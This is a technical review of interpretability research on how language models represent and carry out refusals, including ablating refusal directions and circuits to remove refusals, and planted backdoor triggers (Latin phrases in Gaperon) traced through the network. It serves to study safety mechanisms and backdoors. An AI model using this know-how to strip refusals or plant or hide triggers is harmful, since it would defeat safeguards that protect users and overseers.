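All of this concerns refusals of harmful requests. Joad and colleagues built a separate direction for each of 11 categories of prompt, in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and an older Qwen 7B:

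| Reason for refusing | Categories |
|---|---|
| Safety or content policy | General harmful requests (from two datasets), hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice |
| Limits of the model | Requests it can't carry out, questions that treat it as a person |
| Problems with the request | Incomplete requests, questions with no determinate answer |
| Mistaken refusal | Harmless requests that sound harmful |

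Each direction was the difference in means between 32 prompts from its category and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions ranged from −0.06 (incomplete requests and mistaken refusals) to 0.92 (hate speech and crime). Directions from repeated samples of the same category had cosine similarities of about 0.98, so the small samples don't explain the differences between categories. The safety and content-policy directions formed one cluster with mistaken refusals, and the remaining four formed another.

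Steering gave much more uniform results. With enough strength, nearly every direction made the models refuse almost everything, harmful or not. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which produced refusals only about half the time in Qwen and about two thirds of the time in Llama. The directions' effects differed more at lower strengths. At a strength of 60 in Gemma, the incomplete-request direction made the model refuse 47% of harmless prompts, while the crime direction made it refuse all of them.

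The directions also changed the reasons the models gave for refusing. When the researchers steered Gemma with the direction for questions that treat it as a person, it refused harmful requests because, it said, an AI can't do such things. With the crime direction, it usually called the request harmful or illegal. Llama's reasons followed the direction less closely.

Ablation separated the categories more clearly. The researchers removed a single direction built from general harmful prompts and counted how many earlier refusals became answers:

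| Refusals that stopped | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, content policy and mistaken refusals | 96% | 65% | 92% |
| Limits of the model and problems with the request | 25% | 53% | 76% |

In Gemma, most refusals unrelated to safety remained after the safety direction was removed. In Llama, the difference was modest.

The ablation results depend heavily on how the direction is built, though. The direction in the table came from 32 harmful prompts in the WildGuardMix dataset, and ablating it stopped 76% of all Gemma's refusals. A direction from another 32 harmful prompts in the same dataset stopped only 2%. The paper also reports that a direction built from all 11 categories stopped 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model, and takes this as a sign of a shared core. But its appendix indicates that these are the best results from several ways of building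 the direction, and the Qwen figure matches the one for harmful prompts alone. Directions from simple mixtures of the categories stopped only 27% to 46% of refusals on average.

Joad and colleagues looked for the shared core more directly with sparse autoencoders. For each category, they ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on harmless prompts that the model answered. Steering with the average of the top ten features again pushed the model towards refusing everything, while random features had much weaker effects. Some of the top features recurred across categories, but others were specific, such as one for requests to transcribe audio that the model can't hear.

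The paper measures the size of the core by comparing the top 1,000 of 16,384 features for each category. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 features appeared in all 11 lists. This probably overstates the overlap, because few SAE features are active at any one token, so a list of 1,000 may include many that hardly differ between refused and answered prompts. The features' meanings are also uncertain, because a language model wrote the labels and they changed with the data. For example, it labeled one feature as missing input in the combined data, but as malware and doxxing in the crime data.

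Different kinds of refusal look more similar when the prompts are better matched. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four prompts, each on one topic and in one format. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model can't know, such as the phone number of an invented person, and one asks for something it shouldn't give, such as a real person's private number. The other two are close copies that the model should answer. Across three models and fine-tuned versions of each, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a peak cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79.

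The overlap was asymmetric. A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their controls was 80% to 86% accurate on refusals for lack of knowledge, but a probe trained on refusals for lack of knowledge was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues conclude that the decision to refuse forms first and the specific reason forms in later layers. This may oversimplify the order, since the gap in accuracy between the two probes already appears in early layers.

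### Controlling a behaviour without being all of it

The results are easier to reconcile if many internal signals feed into a shared decision. Suppose each token again has two numbers, *a* and *b*, both zero on a harmless prompt, and the model refuses whenever *a* + *b* is above 5.

If a harmful request sets both numbers to 4, the total is 8 and the model refuses. Removing either number leaves a total of 4, so the model answers. Adding 6 to either number on a harmless prompt makes the model refuse. Any mixture of the two directions with non-negative weights also works, so the directions form a two-dimensional cone, even though the model decides using only the total. Because a cone can exist when there is only one decision variable, the test for representational independence is more informative than finding a cone.

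Suppose instead that harm raises only *a* and an unclear request raises only *b*, each to 6. The two directions have a cosine of zero, but steering with either one causes refusal. Removing *a* stops refusals of harmful requests but not of unclear ones. Removing an equal mixture of the two stops both, because (6, 0) becomes (3, −3) and the total falls to zero.

This threshold account reproduces much of the evidence: many directions can cause refusal, removing one may stop only some kinds of refusal, and removing a well-chosen mixture can stop more. It also explains how one direction can be enough to control a behaviour that the model represents in several dimensions. An intervention only has to move the total above the threshold to cause a refusal, or below it to prevent one, even if the other signals remain.

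In Gemma, removing the direction for incomplete requests stopped none of the refusals in the test, including refusals of incomplete requests, although adding the same direction could cause refusals. Perhaps other components compensate for the ablation, or perhaps the direction found from 32 prompts captures only part of the refusal mechanism.

### Refusing for lack of authorisation

None of the 11 categories tests refusal for lack of authorisation. The category with the closest name, unqualified professional advice, concerns the model's lack of qualifications, not the user's. A proper test would keep the request the same and change only the user's permission. The privacy prompts in Son and colleagues' data instead change whose information the user wants, and they don't specify whether the user has a right to it.

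The closest evidence comes from models instructed to refuse. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, told Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B to refuse every request, then asked them harmless questions, such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. These refusals depend on a rule in the prompt rather than on harm, much as a refusal for lack of a key might.

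They measured how many directions it takes to control a refusal, expecting control to improve with each added direction up to some number and then level off. For refusals of harmful requests, control leveled off after one direction in both models. This held even when the prompt also told the model to refuse harmful requests, so the presence of an instruction alone doesn't make a refusal harder to control. But removing the safety directions did not reliably stop refusals of harmless questions, and neither did removing up to five directions built for that kind of refusal.

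Those five directions may have failed mainly because of how the researchers built them. The safety directions came from activations at the end of harmful and harmless prompts. The others came from activations at the end of written refusals and answers, after the model had processed the whole reply. Removing three or more directions also began to make Qwen's output incoherent. The failure of the safety directions is more useful as evidence because they worked well on harmful requests.

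A refusal for lack of authorisation could therefore have its own direction, or one that overlaps only partly with the usual one. This matters most when the restricted request is harmless, such as a question about a colleague's salary or the medical questions that SudoLM answers only when given its key. A low reading on the standard refusal direction wouldn't show that the model had accepted a credential, because the model might be refusing for a reason that this direction doesn't capture.

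In the earlier firewall example, the restricted request was to write an exploit, so harm and lack of permission came together. Replacing it with the salary question would separate them. Researchers could then subtract the activations with the key from those without it, do the same for an unrestricted question, and take the difference between the two results:

(restricted without key − restricted with key) − (unrestricted without key − unrestricted with key)

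Any effect that the key has equally on both questions cancels out. The remaining difference depends on the combination of a restricted request and a missing key. In the refusal score, this difference is 1 under the conditional rule *r*(1 − *c*) and 0 under the subtraction rule *r* − *c*. Under the subtraction rule, a difference would appear only after the model had turned the score into a decision. None of these studies has made this comparison.

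## Which components turn a recognised request into a refusal?

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise that the request is harmful and then open its reply with a refusal. The refusal direction does not distinguish these two steps, because the harmful requests used to compute it are also the ones the model refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the steps by studying harmful requests that models accept and harmless ones that they refuse.

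### Harmfulness at one token, refusal at another

Zhao and colleagues recorded activations in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that the chat format adds. They had noticed that models refuse much less often when those markers are missing, so refusal seemed to form there.

Activations for harmful instructions that a model refused formed one cluster, and activations for harmless instructions that it answered formed another. Harmful instructions that the model wrongly answered tended to lie closer to the harmful cluster at the last token of the instruction, but closer to the harmless cluster at the last token of the prompt. Harmless instructions that the model wrongly refused made the opposite switch. So activations at the earlier token mostly reflect whether the instruction is harmful,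 and activations at the later token mostly reflect whether the model is about to refuse.

The difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests at the end of the instruction gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only around 0.1. Steering along either direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, so refusal alone doesn't show how their effects differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer for harmless requests, such as one about baking a cake, from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

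The change to "Certainly" is good evidence, because a direction that only made the model decline would be unlikely to produce that word. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence, because the refusal direction may simply favour negative words. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, adding the direction to a question about making a bomb changes a correct "Certainly" to "No", and they confirmed in reply to a reader of their LessWrong post that they count "No" as a refusal in this test. A "No" about the cake therefore doesn't show that the model still judges the request harmless.

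*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar separation in a multilingual model. The signal distinguishing harmful from harmless requests peaked around layer 9, while the change that accompanies refusal kept growing and was about six times as large at layer 18 as at layer 11. The cosine between the two was at most 0.10 at every layer. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) also reports attention heads in Llama models that keep signalling harm when the model fails to refuse.

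Measuring harm at a single token can mislead, though. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, readings along the harm direction depended on which token ended the instruction. If the harmful prompts in a dataset end with a full stop and the harmless ones don't, the "harmfulness" direction may partly reflect punctuation.

### The same recognition, different responses

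If models represent harm and refusal separately, something has to connect them. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, calls this connection routing, the learned process that maps what a model has recognised to a way of responding. Frank studied it with questions about Chinese politics, which models handle in very different ways. Human reviewers labelled 32 Chinese-language replies from each of four open models. Separately, Frank trained linear probes to tell politically sensitive questions from similar ones about other countries.

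| Model | Most common kind of reply | Probe accuracy on topics left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Propaganda (94%) | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | Propaganda (78%) | 93.8% |
| GLM-4 9B | Accurate answer (88%) | 94.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | Evasion (59%) | 99.0% |

Probes detect political content about equally well in all four models, so a probe's accuracy is almost no help in predicting how a model will respond. Testing on topics left out of training is essential because, with only 48 prompts and thousands of numbers per activation, probes scored 100% on their training data even when Frank shuffled the labels at random.

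GLM-Z1 9B, another model in the study, comes close to trigger-conditioned refusal without a password, because the language of the question acts as a trigger, intentionally or not. It answered all 32 political questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen Square, but refused 3 of 16 in Chinese.

Frank also removed the political direction from several models. Across a panel of 32 reviewed replies, accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 and evasive ones fell from 6 to 4, which only weakly supports Frank's conclusion that the removal mostly eliminated the censorship. In Qwen3-8B, which Frank analysed separately, 39% of replies after the removal described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. In that model, the direction evidently encoded knowledge of the topic as well as the policy for handling it.

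### How to trace the step in between

In *How Alignment Routes* (2026), Frank looked for the components that turn a recognised request into a refusal in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B. The experiments use sets of 120 matched prompt pairs. One set includes "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" paired with the same question about the Berlin Wall, and another pairs harmful requests with harmless ones of similar structure. The experiments use four kinds of measurement.

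**Output attribution** measures how much each component pushes the model directly towards refusing. Every word in the vocabulary has a vector, and the model scores a word by comparing its vector with the final residual stream. Let *x* be what an attention head adds to the residual stream at the end of the prompt, *u* the average vector for words that begin a refusal, and *v* the vector for the first word of the answer to the control question. Leaving out a rescaling step, the head's attribution is

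*x* · (*u* − *v*)

Frank subtracts each head's attribution on the control prompt from its attribution on the sensitive prompt. The difference includes only the head's direct effect on the output, so a head that works by influencing later heads may score close to zero.

**Directional intervention** means changing a head's output along a chosen direction and measuring the effect. Frank subtracts five times the output's component along a direction for sensitive content. This is stronger than ordinary ablation because it reverses the component instead of only removing it.

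**Activation interchange** is a form of activation patching that swaps one head's activations between the two prompts in a pair. To score a swap, Frank first has the model write a short answer to the control question, then measures how unlikely the model finds that answer after each prompt. Call this value *L*(*s*) after the sensitive prompt and *L*(*c*) after the control. The swap gives two numbers:

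necessity = [*L*(*s*) − *L*(*s* with the head's activations from *c*)] / [*L*(*s*) − *L*(*c*)]

sufficiency = [*L*(*c* with the head's activations from *s*) − *L*(*c*)] / [*L*(*s*) − *L*(*c*)]

Suppose *L*(*s*) is 3 and *L*(*c*) is 1, so the gap is 2. If the control's activations reduce *L*(*s*) to 2.9, the head's necessity is 5%. If the sensitive prompt's activations raise *L*(*c*) to 1.02, the head's sufficiency is 1%.

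In the **knockout** test, Frank sets the head's output to zero and repeats the output attribution for later heads. If those heads then contribute less to refusal, they depend at least partly on the removed head.

### One head starts a cascade

Of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 attention heads, those with the largest output attribution are near the end of the network. Head 17 in layer 17 ranked 292nd and supplied less than 1% of the direct signal, but it had the strongest combination of necessity and sufficiency among the ten heads that Frank tested by interchange.

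The position and behaviour of this head, which Frank calls a gate, fit a role between recognition and response. It comes just after layers 15 and 16, where the signal for sensitive content forms. It attends mainly to the sensitive word on sensitive prompts and to punctuation on control prompts. Later heads, which Frank calls amplifiers, are mostly in layers 22 and 23. They attend to formatting and position instead of content and seem to strengthen the existing signal.

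Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B have a similar arrangement at other locations:

| Model | Gate head | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened by knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 17, head 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Layer 13, head 7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Layer 13, head 2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The effect in Qwen is small but unlikely to be chance. Frank randomly flipped the signs of the results 10,000 times, and none of the flipped sets matched the observed effect. The knockout effect also seems partly specific to the gate. In a check on 20 pairs, removing the gate weakened the later heads by an average of 10.5%, while removing random heads at a similar depth weakened them by 3.9%.

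The word "cascade" does not fully fit the pattern, because in each model one of the later heads pushed harder towards refusal after the knockout. In Phi, this was the head that Frank elsewhere calls the top amplifier.

### How much does the gate matter?

The percentages in the table do not measure each head's share of refusal, because part of the gap reflects the change of subject. An answer about the Berlin Wall is a poor reply to a question about Tiananmen, even for a model that discusses both. Qwen also refused only 9 of the 120 political questions, eight of them about Tiananmen. Most of the evidence for its gate therefore comes from prompts it answered in some form, and the head may influence how Qwen discusses a topic more than whether it refuses.

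Tests of actual replies show that a single head does little. In an automated count, Phi refused 30 of 30 harmful requests both before and after Frank ablated its gate. A larger test used human labels:

| Heads altered in Phi-4-mini | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| Gate head only | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 of 33 |
| Ten top-ranked heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |
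| A mixed group of 26 heads | 14 of 33 |

Refusal in Phi seems to depend on heads spread across several layers, and no single one is necessary. The test didn't include ten random heads as a control, so it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from disturbing that many heads at once. In Gemma, altering all the selected groups of heads together only reduced refusals from 30 to 29 out of 30.

Frank ran the first three measurements on nine more models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and found candidate heads with a necessity between 1.0% and 4.7%. Frank did not run the knockout test on these models. The choice of head can also depend on the prompts. In Llama 3.2 3B, the leading candidate moved from layer 13 to layer 27 when the number of pairs rose from 16 to 120.

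Removing a larger set of components has a much stronger effect. *SafeEvo* (2026) describes circuits that contain less than 1% of the parameters of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Setting the circuits' outputs to zero reduced the refusal rate on harmful requests to between 0% and 0.63%. This is consistent with Frank's results, because 1% of an 8-billion-parameter model is 80 million parameters, many times the size of one attention head. A circuit of that size can still be spread across much of the network.

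### Contributions from outside the attention heads

Each transformer layer also has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes each token separately. In Qwen3-8B, MLPs contributed about 23% of the direct push towards refusal on the full set of political questions, and about 61% on prompts about a single topic. When Frank scored interchange by its effect on the sensitive-content signal, the strongest MLP layers had two to four times the influence of the gate head. Frank did not work out what those layers compute, so a large part of the mechanism remains unexplained.

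*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) tested whether MLP outputs can control refusal. It used the usual difference between harmful and harmless prompts as a steering direction, but measured it in the output of a single component before the network added that output to the residual stream. On Mistral 7B, steering with a direction from the MLPs reduced a jailbreak's success rate from 100% to 0%, while a direction from the attention outputs only reduced it to 85%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 27.5% to 2.5% with the MLP direction and to 0% with the attention direction. These tests show that MLP outputs contain a usable refusal signal, but not that the MLPs determine whether the model refuses.

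Bosco and Srinivasan also studied Falcon-Mamba 7B, which has no attention and instead passes information between tokens through a state that it updates at each token. They converted Llama's refusal direction to Falcon-Mamba's activation space with a rotation and removed it there. Harmful replies rose from 10.5% to 44.0%, compared with 9.0% when they removed a random direction. So refusal doesn't require attention heads, although transformers partly rely on them to refuse.

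Falcon-Mamba also has an internal signal that distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts but doesn't control whether the model refuses. The signal is a setting that governs how strongly each token updates the running state, and it separates the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.95. When Bosco and Srinivasan held it constant, refusals didn't change.

MLPs could matter even more when refusal depends on a credential. Once attention has moved information about the key and the request to the same token, an MLP there can compute a combination such as "restricted and no key". A search limited to attention heads could show how information about the key reaches that token but miss where the model applies the rule.

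### Three places where a credential could act

None of these experiments involved a credential, but they suggest three places where one could take effect. In the firewall example, the key could act on recognition, so that the model no longer recognises the exploit request as one to refuse. It could act on the intermediate step, so that the model still recognises the request but the gate and amplifiers don't respond. Or it could act on the final output, where a late component cancels a refusal signal that has already built up.

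Researchers could distinguish these by giving the model the same restricted request with and without the key and comparing three signals:

| Where the key acts | Recognition signal at the end of the request | Output of the gate and amplifiers | Refusal signal in later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Weaker with the key | Weaker | Never builds up |
| Intermediate step | Unchanged | Weaker | Never builds up |
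| Final output | Unchanged | Unchanged | Builds up, then disappears |

The earliest signal that changes when the key is added is the best guide to where the key acts, because everything after it is likely to change too. To test causation, researchers could keep the key in the prompt and restore one signal at a time to its value without the key. If restoring only the recognition signal brings the refusal back, the key acts on recognition. If that has no effect but restoring the gate and amplifiers does, the key acts on the intermediate step. Single heads matter so little in Phi that researchers would probably have to restore a whole group of them together.

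Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely altered its internal harmfulness signal. Fine-tuning a model to accept a key may also leave recognition intact and change a later step. But how closely refusal follows recognition depends on the model and its training. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that deliberately ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that model families commit to a refusal at different stages, and that GPT-OSS, which reasons before it answers, can detect harm and still be argued out of refusing. In such a model, measurements at the end of the prompt could miss the point where the key takes effect.

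The recognition signal also has to match the restriction, so for the salary question, researchers would need a direction that separates restricted from unrestricted questions rather than harmful from harmless ones. Researchers can also test where the key acts by placing it after the request. Most language models process text from left to right, so a key in that position can't change the activations at the request's own tokens. If a model trained this way still unlocks, the key must act on a later step.

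## What happens inside a model between reading a trigger and changing its output?

Researchers have traced one kind of trigger most of the way from its own tokens to the first word of the output. The trigger makes a model that is continuing an English text switch to French or German, and it is unrelated to refusal. Three 2026 studies from the French research institute Inria analyze the mechanism in Gaperon, Inria's family of open French-English language models.

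### Why study a harmless trigger?

In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) planted two three-word Latin triggers during pretraining. "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" switches the output to French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" switches it to German. For each trigger, 25,600 training passages began in English, contained the trigger and continued in the other language. Each passage appeared once in training, among two to four trillion tokens of other text. On 1,000 new English documents, the triggers switched the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters, called 1B in later papers) to French 91.2% of the time and to German 89.6%. The rates were 98.9% and 98.3% for the 8B model, and 99.3% and 99.0% for the 24B model.

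Switching a model's output to French is harmless, so researchers can study a strong backdoor without releasing a model that does something dangerous. The switch is also easy to measure, because software can identify the language of a text, whereas judging whether an answer is harmful takes more interpretation. Since the models can write French without a trigger, researchers can compare triggered French with ordinary French.

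The language trigger differs from a credential mainly in that it works whatever the text is about. In the terms of the firewall example, the model only has to compute *c*, the presence of the key, and never has to combine it with *r*, the type of request. Language and refusal can also vary separately. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.2 1B refused a harmful request in Spanish, and steering along a language direction made it refuse in English instead. This is a single example from a small model, and GLM-Z1 refuses some political questions only in Chinese, which shows that language and refusal can interact.

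### An early signal and some familiar heads

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared each real trigger with ten fake ones. The fake triggers were also in Latin, with the same number of tokens in each word, because otherwise any difference might come from the presence of Latin alone. They placed a trigger after 20 to 100 words of English and patched activations from the run with the real trigger into a run with a fake one. They measured how much more likely this made the model to continue with the first token of a French or German translation.

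The trigger signal forms at the trigger's last token within the first 7.5% to 12.5% of the layers in the 8B model, and within the first four to seven layers in the 24B model. The paper's range for all three sizes is 7.5% to 25% of depth, but the German trigger in the 1B model doesn't fit this range well. Its signal appears first at an earlier token and reaches the last token only around layer 12 of 16.

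Lasnier and colleagues also ranked individual attention heads in two ways. For the trigger ranking, they patched heads between real and fake triggers. For the language ranking, they left triggers out and patched between a French context and an English one, with the continuation in French both times, and did the same for other languages. They then compared the top ten heads in each ranking using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number of different heads on the two lists together. If *n* heads appear on both lists of ten, the index is

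*n* / (20 − *n*)

Across the three models, each trigger and its own language had three to six of their ten heads in common, giving an index of 0.18 to 0.43. In the 8B model, they shared five heads for French (0.33) and six for German (0.43). Two random sets of ten from that model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average.

Random sets are an easy comparison to beat, though, because both rankings score heads by their effect on the same kind of word. A head near the end of the network that promotes French words could rank high on both, regardless of how the trigger's effect reached it. The most prominent shared heads for French are in layers 27 and 30 of 32, where one would expect such heads.

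The heads' outputs are better evidence of reuse. Lasnier and colleagues took the most strongly shared head in each model and compared its average output after a trigger with its average output after ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity was 0.13 for French in the 1B model and between 0.37 and 0.80 in the other five cases. The French and German outputs were much less similar to each other.

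Ablating the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German text, both after the trigger and after a German context, but had almost no effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models learned other ways to produce French because it made up a large share of their training data. The shared heads in the 8B model therefore take part in the French switch but aren't necessary for it.

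### From nine tokens to one position

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8B model in more detail. The trigger is nine tokens long, with three tokens for each of its three words. The prompts end with the trigger, so the model predicts the next word from the position of the trigger's last token.

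To measure the switch, Kulumba and colleagues averaged the model's next-token scores for a set of French tokens and subtracted the average for a set of English ones. The median difference was 5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it. They then corrupted the trigger by replacing the vectors that enter the first layer at the trigger's nine tokens with random noise. With the trigger corrupted, they restored one part of the network at a time to its original activations. A part's recovery is the share of the lost difference that restoring it brings back, calculated like Frank's sufficiency score. For example, if corrupting the trigger lowers the difference from 5.5 to −0.9 and restoring one part raises it to 3.1, that part recovers 4.0 of the lost 6.4, or about 62%.

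At the start of the network, the information is spread over all nine tokens. Restoring all nine positions there recovers almost the whole effect, while restoring only the last position recovers almost none. Between layers 3 and 7, recovery from the last position alone rises steeply because many attention heads copy information about the earlier tokens into that position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for 20% to 25%. Scrambling the nine tokens reduced the effect of every head measured in these layers to about zero.

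Exactly how early the signal appears depends on how the researchers corrupt the trigger. Noise often made the model produce gibberish, so they repeated some tests with common English words in place of the trigger. Restoring the last position at layer 3 then recovered 47% of the effect, compared with 1% under noise. From layer 7 on, the two methods gave nearly the same results. Using English words is closer to Lasnier and colleagues' use of fake triggers, which may be why Lasnier and colleagues found the signal a little earlier.

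The heads don't seem to check the trigger as a single sequence. Scrambling its tokens across word boundaries cut the share of prompts that favoured French from 98% to 12%. Reordering the three whole words usually had little effect. Four of the five other orders still worked at least 96% of the time, and only complete reversal reduced the rate much, to 69.8%. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads first put each word together and then add the three words up, so their order wouldn't matter. This doesn't explain the drop under complete reversal, which they suggest may clash with the positions later heads expect.

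Backdoors added by fine-tuning can respond to even looser matches to their trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to print a hostile phrase after a five-token trigger, then tested random selections of the trigger's tokens. A single token worked about half the time in Gemma 3 270M. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more, while Phi-4-mini was stricter.

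Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, while the tokens of the prompt that follows attend to them only weakly. The pattern was weaker in a model trained to write insecure code, where the output has to suit the request. It should probably be weaker still for a credential, because the credential's effect has to depend on what the user asks.

### A signal that language probes miss

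After layer 7, the signal mostly persists at the last position without much further processing. Restoring any single MLP between layers 5 and 30 doesn't push the output towards French. Attention in layer 17 recovers 22% of the effect on average, but this varies a lot between prompts, and removing that layer's attention output doesn't reliably stop the switch.

In another test, blocking access to the trigger's tokens only in the last layers changes nothing, but extending the block back towards layer 17 gradually weakens the switch. This suggests that some information about the trigger arrives late, so the assembly in layers 3 to 7 may not be quite complete.

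To test whether the signal resembles the model's representation of French, Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes at each layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of translated sentences. The probes classified natural French text as French at every layer. They classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and late layers, particularly layers 17 to 26, and as French only at the end. Yet replacing the last position's activations with corrupted ones at any layer stopped the model from switching to French. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal is carried in a direction orthogonal to the model's normal language direction.

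The probe result is sound, but the measurements don't fully support the claim that the signal is at right angles to the language direction. When the researchers calculated a French-English direction from each sentence pair, the directions agreed well only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is hardest to detect, there is no stable language direction to compare it with.

Another possibility is that the probes measured the language of the text so far rather than the language the model was about to write. Their training sentences were entirely French or entirely English, so the two were always the same. A triggered prompt is English up to the Latin words, so a probe measuring the language of the text so far would be right to label it English. An English request for a French translation would be a useful control. If the probes also labeled that request English, the signal's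 invisibility to them would be normal when a model plans to write French, and not specific to backdoors.

Srivastav's results give some reason to take this possibility seriously. In Qwen 3.5 2B, removing a Chinese-English direction from early or middle layers left the output at 89% Chinese characters, the same as before. Removing it at the last layer reduced that to 18%. Middle layers can evidently contain information about language that doesn't determine the output's language.

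The conversion to French happens mostly at the end of the model. Restoring the last layer's MLP recovers about 62% of the effect, roughly three times as much as restoring any other component. By that point, the language probes classify triggered prompts as French with near certainty.

### Features that detect the trigger and features that control it

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to divide the signal into smaller parts. They trained SAEs on the 1B and 8B models, but those for the 24B model didn't train reliably. They tested the features separately for detection and control.

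For detection, they compared a feature's activity at the last token of the trigger with its activity on ordinary training text and on translation requests, which help rule out features that respond to any switch of language. An F1 score of 1 means the feature was active on every triggered prompt and nowhere else.

To test whether the features controlled the language switch, they tried to suppress it and to induce it. To suppress it, they replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, zeroed up to ten candidate features, and measured how far the share of French or German continuations fell. They counted a result only if the model still switched language at least half the time with the reconstruction alone. To induce the switch, they added one feature's direction to the activations on English prompts without the trigger. Each test used 100 prompts.

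The results for layer 15 of the 8B model, with SAEs trained on text with extra trigger examples, show how much a feature's ability to detect a trigger can differ from its ability to control the model's output. At all three sites in the table, at least one feature detected each trigger with an F1 of 1.00.

| Activations the SAE was trained on | French induced by steering | French lost after ablation | German induced by steering | German lost after ablation |
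|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 2% | 2 points | 0% | 1 point |
| MLP output | 2% | 2 points | 0% | 4 points |
| Residual stream | 89% | 79 points | 0% | 92 points |

Features in the attention and MLP outputs detected the triggers perfectly but had almost no effect on the text the model generated. In the best French run on the residual stream, ablation reduced French continuations from 82% to 3%, and most of the text returned to English.

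Antoun and colleagues compared the three sites only at layers 15 and 26 in this model, which partly explains this contrast. By layer 15, the trigger signal has been in the residual stream for several layers. Removing a feature from what one layer adds leaves everything earlier layers added, so even a feature that matters could appear to have no effect. SAEs trained on the attention outputs in layers 3 to 7, where heads assemble the trigger, would test more fairly whether features outside the residual stream can control the switch.

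The gap between detection and control also appears outside backdoors. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that features whose meaning matches their effect on the output work much better for steering than features whose meaning matches the text that activates them. *From Input to Output* (2026) examined 215 features and found that the text activating a feature often only partly indicates what the feature promotes. For example, one feature responds to currency terms but promotes words such as "Somalia" and "Mexican".

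### Is suppression easier than induction?

These are the best results by model size for SAEs trained on the models' ordinary mixture of text. Figures in the same row can come from different SAEs.

| Model and layer | Trigger | Best F1 | Induced by steering | Lost after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 8 | French | 0.87 | 98% | 5 points |
| 1B, layer 8 | German | 0.85 | 24% | 4 points |
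| 1B, layer 12 | French | 0.22 | 28% | 2 points |
| 1B, layer 12 | German | 0.25 | 4% | 86 points |
| 8B, layer 15 | French | 0.95 | 95% | 38 points |
| 8B, layer 15 | German | 0.95 | 7% | 2 points |
| 8B, layer 26 | French | 0.30 | 5% | 6 points |
| 8B, layer 26 | German | 0.27 | 0% | 62 points |

In both models, a feature's F1 score for detecting the trigger is a poor guide to how much it controls the output. The two largest effects of ablation come from layers with weak detectors, while the German features at layer 15 of the 8B model detect the trigger well but have little effect on the output.

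Antoun and colleagues conclude that suppressing the language switch is easier than inducing it. They tested this using separate SAEs trained on the residual stream at nearly every layer, with extra trigger examples. In the 1B model, ablation reduced French by at least 80 points at layers 2 to 8 and German by up to 68 points, while steering never induced more than 26% French or 1% German. In the 8B model, ablation was effective in much of the early and middle network, but steering induced at most 54% French and 1% German.

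The table doesn't support this as a general rule. For French, steering had a larger effect than ablation in three of the four rows, most clearly in the 1B model at layer 8. The rule fits German much better but still fails there in the earlier layer of each model.

The paper's explanation for the difference is that German makes up less than 1% of the training text, so one direction may not be enough to make the model start writing it. But Antoun and colleagues also trained SAEs on text without triggers, and at layer 15 of the 8B model, one feature from these SAEs induced German on 93% of prompts. A single direction can therefore make this model write German, but the features that detect the German trigger have different directions.

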